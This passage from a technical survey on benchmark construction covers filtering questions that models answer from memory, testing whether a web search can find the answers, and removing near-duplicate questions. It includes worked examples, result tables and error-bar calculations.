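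*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, makes a similar check by withholding the image. It removes or rewrites an item if a model can infer the answer from the wording, common expectations or quirks of the dataset. Expectations are a particular problem in questions about research, because a paper's proposed method usually beats the alternatives. Hu and colleagues therefore filter out questions whose answers follow from such rules of thumb.

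The form of the answer also affects how easily a model can guess it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which collects mathematics questions, requires answers to be "unguessable", which roughly means that a reader who guesses several times without working anything out has no realistic chance of being right. The answer "11 centimetres" comes close to meeting this standard. The question "About how many years did the closure of the Corvane Bridge last?" fails it, because the gold answer is three and a reader can reach it by trying the numbers from one to five. A model that picks among those five numbers at random has a solve rate of 0.2, so the five-or-more rule would keep the question about 97% of the time.

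### Do search agents search, or check what they already believe?

MiniMax M2.5 scored highest on BrowseComp without tools, answering 44.5% of the questions correctly. Across BrowseComp and three other difficult benchmarks, *LiveBrowseComp* reports scores without tools ranging from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaging 38.9%.

A question counts as solved in these scores if any of four attempts succeeds, so the scores are higher than single-attempt accuracy. For example, a question with a 20% chance of being solved on each attempt has a 59% chance of being solved at least once in four.

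The researchers then tested how models score when a search can't find the answer. They deleted every document that supported a correct answer from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of labelled documents. The models could still search, but they found only irrelevant or misleading pages. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% with this limited search, and Kimi-K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. The average for six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

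The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and struggle when they find no confirmation. But the instructions may account for part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best guess, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that abandoned a correct guess after finding no support for it was partly following its instructions. The result is strong evidence that the models already knew many of the answers, but weaker evidence that they search badly.

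The third test traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that came from the model's own reasoning and hadn't appeared in the retrieved pages. The share rose above 60% in the later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Guessing isn't necessarily a bad way to search, since people also form a hunch and look it up.

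### Writing questions about facts too new to remember

For their own benchmark, which has a 90-day limit on facts, the researchers collected events from six databases covering news, film and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They discarded events that had received wide attention, because models might learn about them within days through later training. They also discarded facts that might soon change, such as box-office totals.

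People wrote the questions, and a separate team reviewed every one. Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and discarded the question if they found substitutes for all of it. To look for other correct answers, they had four models with search tools attempt each question eight times, then checked every different answer by hand. They also gave each question to three people, and dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

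No model scored above 2% on the final 335 questions without tools. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 percentage points below their BrowseComp scores. The paper's summary gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, which doesn't match its table. MiniMax M2.5, which answered the most BrowseComp questions from memory, scored lowest on the new questions with search. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score, but its score dropped the least, and it scored higher on the new questions than five of the other six open models.

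To check whether the new questions were simply harder, the researchers gave questions from both benchmarks to people who hadn't helped write them, who solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones in similar amounts of time. This supports the view that the models lost an advantage from memory. However, all the models relied on the same search service, which may cover new and obscure pages less well than older ones, and this could also have hurt their performance on the new questions.

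### Why a pass expires

A closed-book test shows only what particular models could answer on a particular date. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark that includes questions about historical financial statistics, removed the questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. By the time the paper came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

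Newer models may have trained on more text or memorized more of the same text. They may also be better at guessing, as GPT-5.6 was on the Ukrainian exam. If a private document becomes public, later models may train on it and be able to answer questions about it from memory.

Questions about recent facts can also become answerable from memory over time. *LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May 2026, so by December its newest facts were more than six months old, and models trained after its release may have learned them. Researchers can repeat the original test using its saved versions, but the questions in those versions won't stay new.

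Designers should therefore publish the date of the closed-book test and the exact models used to filter questions, then rerun the test for every new model they evaluate. Suppose a new model answers 30 of a benchmark's 300 questions from memory. Dropping those 30 for that model alone would give it a different test from the others. Designers can drop them for every model and recalculate all the scores, but this may put the new model at a disadvantage, because only questions it answered correctly are removed. Or they can keep all 300 and publish each model's closed-book score beside its main score, so readers can see how much of the result memory could explain.

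## Testing whether a web search gives the answer

A question that no filter model can answer from memory may still be easy for a model with a search tool. Builders check for this in three ways, which differ in how much searching they allow:

- In a snippet test, a program pastes the question into a search engine and looks for the gold answer in the results.
- In a one-search test, a model makes one search, reads what comes back and answers.
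- In an agent test, a search agent works on the question until it answers or uses up a fixed budget of searches and page visits.

The closed-book test should come before any of them, because a model that already knows the answer will give it whatever the search returns.

### One item under three tests

One item might be "A sinking pier closed a bridge for three years. At which college did the bridge's designer teach?", with the gold answer "Tarn College". Suppose a local history page tells the story of the Corvane Bridge, a register of bridges names Ines Marlow as its designer, and an obituary of Marlow mentions the college.

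| Test | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet test, first 30 results | The local history page comes up, but no result contains "Tarn College" | Not found |
| One-search test | The model learns the bridge's name and has no search left for the designer | Not found |
| Agent test, ten searches | The agent searches for the bridge, then its designer, then the designer's college | Found after three searches |

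The item is web-findable with ten searches but not with one, so "not web-findable" means little without a budget.

The snippet test is easy to run but crude. If the gold answer is "3" or "1961", it will turn up in the results by accident. The test also misses answers that are further down a page than the search engine's excerpt. A small change of wording can bring up different pages, so *LiveBrowseComp* required its question writers to check trivial rewordings of each question as well as the original.

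### "Google-proof" questions

Researchers tested human-written questions against the web before language models began writing benchmark questions. GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises a test in which GPQA's designers gave the questions to highly skilled people who weren't experts in the subject. These non-experts got 34% right, even though they could use the whole web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%.

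Blind guessing would score 25%, so if the non-experts guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they worked it out for only about 12% of the questions.

The web helped so little because the questions require an understanding of the field, and someone who can't follow a physics paper gains little from finding it. GPQA's "Google-proof" label therefore reflects what the searchers knew as much as what is on the web, and it doesn't carry over to a model with physics knowledge.

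Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the independent evaluator Vals AI, the expert checkers answered each question correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. The limit on non-experts is fairly loose, since a question they solve half the time has a 50% chance of meeting it.

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.0% on Diamond, or about 190 of the 198 questions, for the model it announced in September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among its legacy evaluations. Vals AI's published prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning and mention no search tool. Models no longer need to look up the answers, though these may still be hard to find.

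OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) uses facts that are easy to understand but hard to find. The question writers started with a person, place or thing and then chose properties that together identify it (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*). One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series. The clues are that one actor was born in Tennessee, another was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third had a father who spent over three decades in law enforcement.

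*LakeQA* (2026) reports that BrowseComp's writers had to check that up to five simple searches did not directly reveal the answer, and that the best models of the time, including OpenAI's deep research agent, failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions to the question. The five searches are probably the weakest check, because a writer who knows the intended route may not think of the query that an outsider would try.

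Early results suggested that these checks had worked. Allabadi and colleagues note that most systems in OpenAI's original tests scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%. Steel.dev's leaderboard also lists 93.3% for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5 and 84.0% for AREX-2, an open system with only 27 billion parameters. Memory and leaked answer keys may account for part of these scores, but a search agent can now probably answer a question that met the 2025 instructions.

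### Why a builder also needs a lower limit

If a builder removes every question that an agent can solve, some of the remaining questions will be hard, and others will have no answer that anyone could find. For example, the obituary of Ines Marlow may have gone offline, or the search tool may never have indexed it.

The gold answer may also be wrong. Li checked obscure Wikidata facts against the web. Facts about where a river ends passed 100% of the time, founding years about 95%, founders 75% and company headquarters 25%. The headquarters facts failed mostly because Wikidata still gave an old location. If a question's gold answer is an old headquarters, a search that finds the current one would be marked wrong, and the answer would look impossible to find on the web.

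*REDSearcher* (2026), a method for training search agents, drops a question if the answer does not appear in the snippets from the top 50 search results. LiveBrowseComp, by contrast, rules out questions whose answers appear in the first three pages of results. With ten results to a page, a question would satisfy both rules only if its answer first appeared between positions 31 and 50.

REDSearcher's questions are not easy, however. An agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about 40% of them, and people solved 47% in 30 minutes. A snippet can contain the right name without any sign that it is the answer, so a match in a snippet test is weak evidence that a question is too easy, especially if the match is far down the results.

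*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct check that drops questions whose solution depends on pages the search tool can't reach. Its difficulty filter then keeps a question if a strong model's solve rate is at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never solves it. The second condition lets through questions that neither model ever solves, so the separate checks on page access and gold answers have to remove the unsolvable ones.

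The simplest way to prove that a search can find an answer is to have an agent find it. But if a builder requires this for every item, the benchmark can contain only questions that the best current agent can answer. LiveBrowseComp's writers instead provide the proof themselves. They record every page they visit and set out the chain of evidence, which reviewers then retrace. A program could run a similar check on generated items. For the Marlow question, it would confirm that a search for "Corvane Bridge designer" returns the register and that a search for "Ines Marlow college" returns the obituary.

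### S3-R1: keeping what a search can solve

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, generated multi-hop questions to train a small search agent, and kept only those whose answers a search could recover. Their check has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the question, answers it from the source documents alone.
2. A program searches the collection with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and takes the top 40.
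3. Gemini answers again, this time from those 40 documents.
4. The program compares the two answers and keeps the question if they are similar enough.

The measure of similarity is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of words in the second answer that also occur in the first, and *R* is the share of words in the first that also occur in the second. If the source documents give "11 centimetres" and the search gives "sunk 11 centimetres", then *P* = 2/3, *R* = 1 and F1 = 0.8. The wrong answer "12 centimetres" still scores 0.5 because it shares a word, so a low threshold would be risky for numerical answers.

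A program that copies this check also needs a separate rule to reject questions for which Gemini finds no answer. The prompt tells Gemini to reply "Answer not found in documents" in that case, and two such replies would match perfectly.

The 40 documents are more than the agent can get in training, where it can retrieve five per turn for up to five turns. Goel and colleagues reason that if Gemini can pick out the evidence from 40 loosely relevant documents, the search tool can at least reach that evidence. The agent then has to learn to find it with narrower searches.

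Goel and colleagues keep a question when one broad search recovers the answer, because a small model learns little from questions it can never solve. Someone building a test of search skill would make the opposite decision and discard many of these questions.

The check helped with training. Training on the generated questions raised the agent's exact-match score on HotpotQA from 44.1% to 48.3%, and a version trained on unchecked questions did worse than the full method. These results don't show whether the questions would separate strong agents from weak ones in a benchmark. The search also covered only the documents that the MuSiQue dataset refers to, a far smaller collection than the web.

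A benchmark builder can still apply the idea by searching for each answer with a small budget and a much larger one, and keeping the items whose answers are found only with the larger budget.

### Search questions from Wikipedia and knowledge graphs

The search test in the FACTS suite has 1,884 questions, of which people wrote 328. Cheng and colleagues generated the rest in three ways.

| Subset | How the questions arise | Search filter | Final number |
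|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | People write them | No one-step answer on the first page of results, and Gemini 1.5 fails with search | 328 |
| Wiki Two-Hop | A question about an obscure entity has its name replaced with a description from Google's knowledge graph | None | 932 |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | Gemini combines facts from a Wikipedia article and others that are moderately similar to it | Gemini fails with search | 268 |
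| KG Hops | Common graph queries, such as an actor's films and a film's release date, join into a longer one | None described | 356 |

In the Two-Hop set, for example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" could become "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". For all four sets, three people had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The researchers then dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search.

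Cheng and colleagues give the final size of the Multi-Doc set but not the share of questions that its search filter removed. As a rough guide, Gemini models of the time answered 38% of the Two-Hop questions with search, so the same filter would have removed about that share of them. The models also answered 30% without search, so they could have answered most of the removed questions from memory.

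One Multi-Doc question asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years, which is 5821. A snippet test can't show whether this question is too easy, because no page is likely to give the sum, even if three simple searches would give the three years. Any question that ends in a calculation needs at least a one-search test, and preferably an agent test.

Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the finished questions with an average of 3.4 searches each, and GPT-5 answered 77.7% with 4.3. Ten searches per question would therefore probably be enough to find most of the answers. The questions suit a benchmark comparing how well models use a search tool, but they would be a poor test of knowledge that a search can't provide.

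*LoHoSearch* (2026) builds questions from a graph and uses several agents of different strengths to look for alternative answers. It then removes questions that an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 solves repeatedly over several attempts. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares dated copies of Wikidata and writes questions about the changes. A database query confirms that each question has only one answer in the newer copy, though this doesn't rule out other answers on the web.

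Pipelines for training data use similar filters. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one that first removes questions that a model without tools answers correctly at least once in eight attempts, then those that an early search agent solves within a few steps. *SearchArt* (2026) discards a question if one straightforward query retrieves the evidence, or if a strong model's answers vary between attempts. Discarding questions because answers vary would be a mistake in a benchmark, because an agent that can't solve a hard question often gives a different wrong answer each time.

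### What makes the results unstable

OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* results page shows how much a search test depends on its settings. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, ran the same models with different search engines and budgets. The models could read excerpts from the results but couldn't open pages. This table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

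| Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Parallel | 30.8 | 57.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3 | 65.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Parallel | 43.7 | 60.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 33.7 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Parallel | 23.7 | 42.5 | 56.0 |

With Perplexity, Claude Opus 5 failed on 33.5% of the questions when it had five turns and on 11% when it had 25. So with 25 turns, the same model could probably answer about two-thirds of the questions it fails in a five-turn test. This estimate is rough because the runs did not all cover the same number of questions.

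The choice of model matters just as much. With Parallel and 25 turns, Opus 5 scored 30 points higher than Luna. The best filter model also depends on the number of turns, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Opus 5 with one turn but lower with 25. Some of the one-turn successes must come from memory, because models can answer many BrowseComp questions without searching.

A builder can save money by running a cheaper agent first and a stronger one only on the questions it misses. With Perplexity and 25 turns, Opus 5 cost $0.99 per question, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost under $0.08 and scored 77.0%. For 1,000 drafts as hard as BrowseComp, running DeepSeek on all of them and Opus 5 on the 230 or so it misses would cost about $300, compared with $990 for using Opus 5 alone. In practice the saving would be somewhat smaller, because the remaining questions are harder and take longer.

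Scores also depend on who writes the query. Opus 5 scored 11% to 12% when a program searched for the question before the model started, and 29% to 36% when the model had one turn to search for itself. A lower reasoning setting in the runs with automatic search may explain part of the gap. One turn can also include several searches. In one run that OpenRouter published, the model used its only turn on two broad searches, found many candidates and stopped without giving an answer. The grader counts this as a failure, but it is weak evidence about whether the answer could be found.

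How an agent manages its history can change its score. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5 at 78.6% on BrowseComp when it periodically discards its history, and at 69.0% when it condenses the history.

Search results also vary. Allabadi and colleagues found that the same query returned pages in a different order each time, so they repeated each query and used the pages that came up most often. Engines also index different pages, and some sites block automated tools, so an answer that one search tool misses may be easy to find with another. FACTS gives every model the same engine, Brave, which makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't show how easy the answers are to find with other engines. Using a fixed collection of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does, makes a test repeatable but doesn't show whether the answers can be found on the live web.

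Dates matter most for facts that change. *LiveSearch* (2026) stores each of its financial questions as a program that fetches the current answer, and 70% of the answers changed over three consecutive days. Models' average accuracy could stay level while the questions they got right changed, so a builder who reruns a search test should compare the results item by item. The year a bridge closed won't change, but someone may publish a new page that puts that year at the top of the search results.

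### What to report

A claim that an item is not web-findable needs these details:

- the model, its reasoning setting and the date of the test
- the search engine, any blocked sites, and whether the model could open pages
- the budget in searches and page visits, since a "turn" can include several of each
- whether the model wrote its own queries or a program searched for the question text
- the number of attempts, and how many successes led to removal
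- whether a find meant a matching phrase in the results or a correct final answer
- the same model's closed-book result
- the pages that prove the answer can be found, with saved copies
- how many items the builder removed as too easy to find, and how many as impossible to find

The number of attempts matters because agents are inconsistent. If an agent fails an item five times out of five, its true solve rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten failures out of ten lower that limit to 26%.

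A reader could check a claim like this one about the Ines Marlow question: "On 1 December 2026, Claude Opus 5 at high effort failed to name Tarn College in ten attempts without search and in ten attempts with one Brave search each, where it could open any page in the results. Saved copies of the local history page, the register and the obituary support the answer."

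## Removing repeated questions

The closed-book and search tests check each item separately, so a set can pass both and still contain repeated questions. A builder therefore also has to compare the items with one another. Suppose the set already contains "How far had the northern pier of the Corvane Bridge sunk when engineers closed the bridge?" A second item can repeat it in four ways.

| What repeats | Example of a second item | How to detect it |
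|---|---|---|
| The wording | How far had the northern pier of the Corvane Bridge sunk when engineers shut the bridge? | Word overlap |
| The fact, in other words | What drop in one of its supports put the Corvane crossing out of use? | Embedding similarity |
| The source | When did the Corvane Bridge reopen? | Number of items per source |
| The template or reasoning step | How far had the Aldmoor Viaduct tilted when its owners shut it? | Number of items per template |

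### Shared words and similar meanings

The simplest check counts the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used it on official exam questions about teaching, and treated two questions as duplicates if their similarity score was above 90 out of 100. In many exam years, more than 30% of the questions also appeared in another year.

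Haas and colleagues, who cleaned up SimpleQA, compared its questions using TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the rest of the set. They reviewed by hand every pair with a similarity above 0.4. This caught eight questions about the codes of Indian vehicle registration offices and seven about episodes of *South Park*. The questions in each group ask for different facts in almost the same words, so word overlap can also reveal questions written from a template, if the template's wording stays fixed.

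Self-BLEU measures repetition across a whole set. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each question against all the others and averages the results, so a higher figure means more repetition. It doesn't show which questions to remove. It also varies with question length, as Yuan, Feng and colleagues point out in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2026). They instead use the entropy of word frequencies, which is higher when a set uses a larger vocabulary more evenly.

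Word overlap misses a fact that returns in different words. To find it, a program uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness for two lists *u* and *v* is the cosine similarity,

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

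Embeddings can also match questions about different facts, such as when the Corvane Bridge closed and when it reopened. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, embed each question together with its gold answer, which should help to separate these two questions because their answers are 1958 and 1961. Background details can cause the opposite error by making two versions of one request look different, as with DataMorgana's question about a grandfather who drove over the bridge. *COMPREHEND* (2026), which groups prompts from real users, has a language model summarise each prompt's main task in one sentence. To compare two prompts, it adds the similarity of their summaries to the similarity of their full texts.

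### Counting sources and templates

When Haas and colleagues removed repeated questions from SimpleQA, most of the cuts came from a rule that no two questions could cite the same web page, which reduced the set from 4,326 questions to 3,095. They then removed 224 more using embeddings and another 207 using TF-IDF. The page rule is strict because two questions can cite the same page and still test different facts.

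These three steps removed 38% of the questions. The researchers favoured hard questions when choosing which to keep, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 55.1 to 54.4.

A generation program can limit the number of questions per source document as it generates them, because the source of each question is already recorded. It can also limit the number per template if it records the templates. In *DRBENCHER*, a template is a calculation, such as dividing a city's population by its area. The 354 questions use 129 templates, an average of about 2.7 questions per template, and no entity gets more than three questions, each from a different template. An average can be low even when one template has fifty questions, so a builder should also publish the largest number of questions from any one template.

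If the generator writes freely, there are no templates to count. A builder can instead have a model label the steps each question requires, then check a sample of the labels by hand.

### The near-duplicate graph

Once a program has measured the similarity of every pair, it has to decide which items to drop. *DRBENCHER* treats the items as points in a network:

1. Embed every item.
2. Link each pair with a similarity above a threshold, which *DRBENCHER* sets at 0.7.
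3. Remove the item with the most links.
4. Recount the links and repeat until none remain.

Take five invented items:

- A: When did engineers close the Corvane Bridge?
- B: In what year did the Corvane crossing shut to traffic?
- C: How far had the Corvane Bridge's northern pier sunk when engineers closed it?
- D: What drop in its northern pier led engineers to close the Corvane Bridge?
- E: What was the last year that trains used the Aldmoor Viaduct?

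Suppose the embedding model gives these similarities:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| B | | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| C | | | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| D | | | | 0.31 |

Four pairs exceed 0.7: A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D. Item A has three links, C and D have two each, B has one and E has none, so the program removes A, leaving only the link between C and D. *DRBENCHER* breaks ties using each item's total distance from its neighbours, but here C and D are each other's only neighbour, so their totals are equal and the program can drop either one. If it drops D, the final set is B, C and E, which still covers the closing year, the pier and the viaduct.

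Islam and colleagues use a quicker method that goes through the items in order and discards any item too similar to one it has already kept. With the same threshold of 0.7, it would keep A, discard B, C and D, and keep E. It would discard the question about the pier only because A came first.

The graph method can lose facts too. If B were not in the set, items A, C and D would all be linked to one another and the method would keep only one, losing either the fact about the closing year or the one about the pier. A builder should read a sample of the removed items. The method compares the items' text and not their templates, so it also keeps both B and E, although both are questions about the year a crossing went out of use.

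YourBench (Shashidhar et al.) instead groups similar questions, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the size of the group, on the reasoning that a frequently asked concept is important. That may be true when the source covers a concept at length, but if the generator just tends to produce obvious questions, the weights restore the bias that removing repeats was meant to fix.

### Thresholds depend on the embedding model

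Each embedding model spreads texts out differently, so a similarity of 0.8 in one model is not equivalent to 0.8 in another, and published thresholds vary as a result. *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024) chose 0.75 after trying several values and checking the resulting groups by hand each time.

| Benchmark or paper | Embedding model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *DRBENCHER* | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.70 |
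| *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* | text-embedding-3-large | 0.75 |
| Haas and colleagues | Gemini Embeddings | 0.77 |
| Islam and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small | 0.90 |

*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using a percentile, for example linking the closest 1% of pairs under whichever model the builder chooses. This suits the paper's purpose of shrinking an existing benchmark, but it works less well for removing duplicates because some pairs are always the closest 1%. A set of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so the program would link about 5,000 of them even if the set had no repeats. Checking pairs by hand on either side of a proposed threshold is slower, but it shows whether the threshold separates repeated questions from distinct ones.

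The choice of measure matters as well. *DRBENCHER* looks more repetitive than three human-made benchmarks by Self-BLEU but more varied by three embedding models.

### What repetition does to the error bars

The usual margin of error assumes that each item gives independent evidence. Items about the same passage don't, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. For groups of equal size it is approximately

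DEFF = 1 + ρ(*B* − 1)

where *B* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that lies between groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) sets out for repeated judgements.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items in groups of 10, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the benchmark carries about as much information as 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270 independent items. The margin of error grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. For a model that scores 80%, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 percentage points, but the true margin is about 4.8 points.

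These figures are realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares the usual standard errors with ones that allow for groups, using scores from Anthropic's models. The last column here follows from the paper's ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Error with groups ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
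| MGSM (maths questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

MGSM has 10 questions per group, and its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the value in the invented example. RACE-H loses little, so questions that share a passage aren't always redundant.

Miller's method doesn't require equal groups or an estimate of ρ. It calculates the error directly from the scores:

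SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here SE₀ is the usual standard error, *n* is the number of items and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* in the same group. When a model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

The design effect also helps a builder decide whether to delete items. In the invented benchmark, keeping one item from each group would leave 100 independent items, whereas the full set is equivalent to 270. If each group instead held ten paraphrases of one question, ρ might be 0.95. All 1,000 items would then be equivalent to only about 105 independent ones, and deleting nine-tenths of them would lose almost nothing. A builder should therefore keep only one paraphrase of each question, but can often keep different questions from one source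 if the published error bars account for the groups.

### How many generated questions are repeats?

Islam and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write multiple-choice questions from five textbooks, one chapter at a time, and Claude Opus 4.6 check them. In each prompt, they included the questions already accepted from that chapter and instructed Gemini not to reuse their concept, method or reasoning pattern. Their embedding filter still removed 151 of about 2,006 accepted questions, or 7.5%.

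| Subject | Accepted | Removed as repeats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 790 | 104 | 13.2% |
| Personal finance | 213 | 14 | 6.6% |
| Machine learning | 1,003 | 33 | 3.3% |

Corporate finance had twice the rate of repeats that personal finance did, which may be because the generator wrote about 40 drafts per topic in corporate finance and 20 in personal finance. Asking for more questions than a chapter can support tends to produce repeats, and the researchers found less varied questions from short chapters.

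The true rate could be higher. The filter compared questions only within a chapter, so it couldn't catch repeats between the three machine-learning textbooks, which cover some of the same topics. Its threshold of 0.90 would also miss many questions that share a reasoning pattern but little wording. But experts read every remaining question in a random tenth of the chapters and found no near-duplicates within any chapter.

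Training data gives a rougher idea of what happens with fewer safeguards. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), a model reviewed 31,777 generated questions and answers about German law and discarded a quarter of them as unanswerable, unsupported or redundant. The paper doesn't count the redundant ones separately, but rejections were concentrated in the two easiest levels, where paraphrases were most common. The model kept all 441 of the hardest questions, which combined several sections of law.

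Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, studied text that a model generated from 167,034 patient histories. In the questions and answers about medical risks, 51.3% of the tokens belonged to generated text that recurred across records. In the summaries, which the same system wrote once per patient, almost nothing recurred. Looser matching on a sample found only slightly more repetition than exact matching, so most of the repetition was word for word. A benchmark builder whose questions are template-like can remove much of the repetition with an exact-match check before computing embeddings.

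### BenchMaker: more variety and better control of difficulty

Yuan and colleagues compared generated and human-written benchmarks on several kinds of variety. They first had GPT-4o mini write questions in mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning from only a description of the test, with no source texts. They compared these questions with the human-written benchmarks MATH, MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag, with 21 models answering the questions. The generated questions used a narrower vocabulary than the human-written ones in all three areas, and their intended difficulty was almost unrelated to how often the models got them wrong.

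BenchMaker, their improved generator, adds these remedies:

- **Variety.** The generator first lists attributes that a question could have, with several values for each, and the program assigns values at random to each new item. The generator then writes five candidates, and the program keeps the one whose word-frequency entropy differs most from that of the example questions in the prompt.
- **Difficulty labels.** The generator answers each question several times, and the share of answers that disagree with the gold answer becomes the difficulty label. In language understanding, these labels had a correlation of 0.415 with the real error rates, compared with 0.089 when the generator simply rated the difficulty.
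- **Harder questions.** The program feeds the hardest items so far back to the generator as examples to surpass, along with strategies such as adding reasoning steps.
- **Correct answers.** The generator checks its work after each step. If its most common answer later disagrees with the gold answer, it compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one.

In this table, each cell gives the figures for human-written, directly prompted and BenchMaker questions, in that order.

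| Measure | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words (entropy) | 8.03 / 7.11 / 8.93 | 10.40 / 9.61 / 10.17 | 9.17 / 8.17 / 9.05 |
| Variety of meaning (embedding distance) | 0.668 / 0.621 / 0.680 | 0.731 / 0.726 / 0.728 | 0.655 / 0.660 / 0.663 |
| Variety of model behaviour | 0.363 / 0.366 / 0.407 | 0.311 / 0.394 / 0.397 | 0.371 / 0.384 / 0.404 |
| Correlation of difficulty labels with error rates | 0.178 / 0.115 / 0.450 | 0 / 0.037 / 0.461 | 0 / 0.062 / 0.445 |
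| Error rate on the hardest questions | 0.652 / 0.570 / 0.650 | 0.654 / 0.532 / 0.642 | 0.481 / 0.536 / 0.634 |
| Correctness of gold answers (human = 1) | 1 / 0.692 / 0.922 | 1 / 0.882 / 1.032 | 1 / 0.878 / 0.987 |
| Correlation with scores on the human benchmark | – / 0.654 / 0.931 | – / 0.867 / 0.969 | – / 0.844 / 0.946 |

BenchMaker roughly matched the human benchmarks for variety and ranked models similarly, at a cost of about half a cent per question. Directly prompted questions were clearly less varied in meaning only in mathematics, and in commonsense reasoning they were slightly more varied than the human ones, although Yuan and colleagues say that direct prompting produces less variety. The zeros for human difficulty labels probably mean that those benchmarks have no such labels.

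The correctness scores come from another model, o3-mini, and are relative to the human benchmark, so 1.032 doesn't mean every answer was right. When the researchers checked 80 BenchMaker questions themselves, three had wrong answers and three were confusing. The generator is also old, and a program that draws on varied source texts may start with fewer repeats.

### Varied wording can hide one repeated skill

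BenchMaker's measure of model behaviour comes closest to detecting questions that test the same skill. BenchMaker recorded which of the 21 models answered each question correctly, then calculated the share of models that answered one question in a pair correctly and the other incorrectly, averaged over pairs. If the same models solve both questions in a pair, the second adds nothing to the comparison between models, even if the questions look different.

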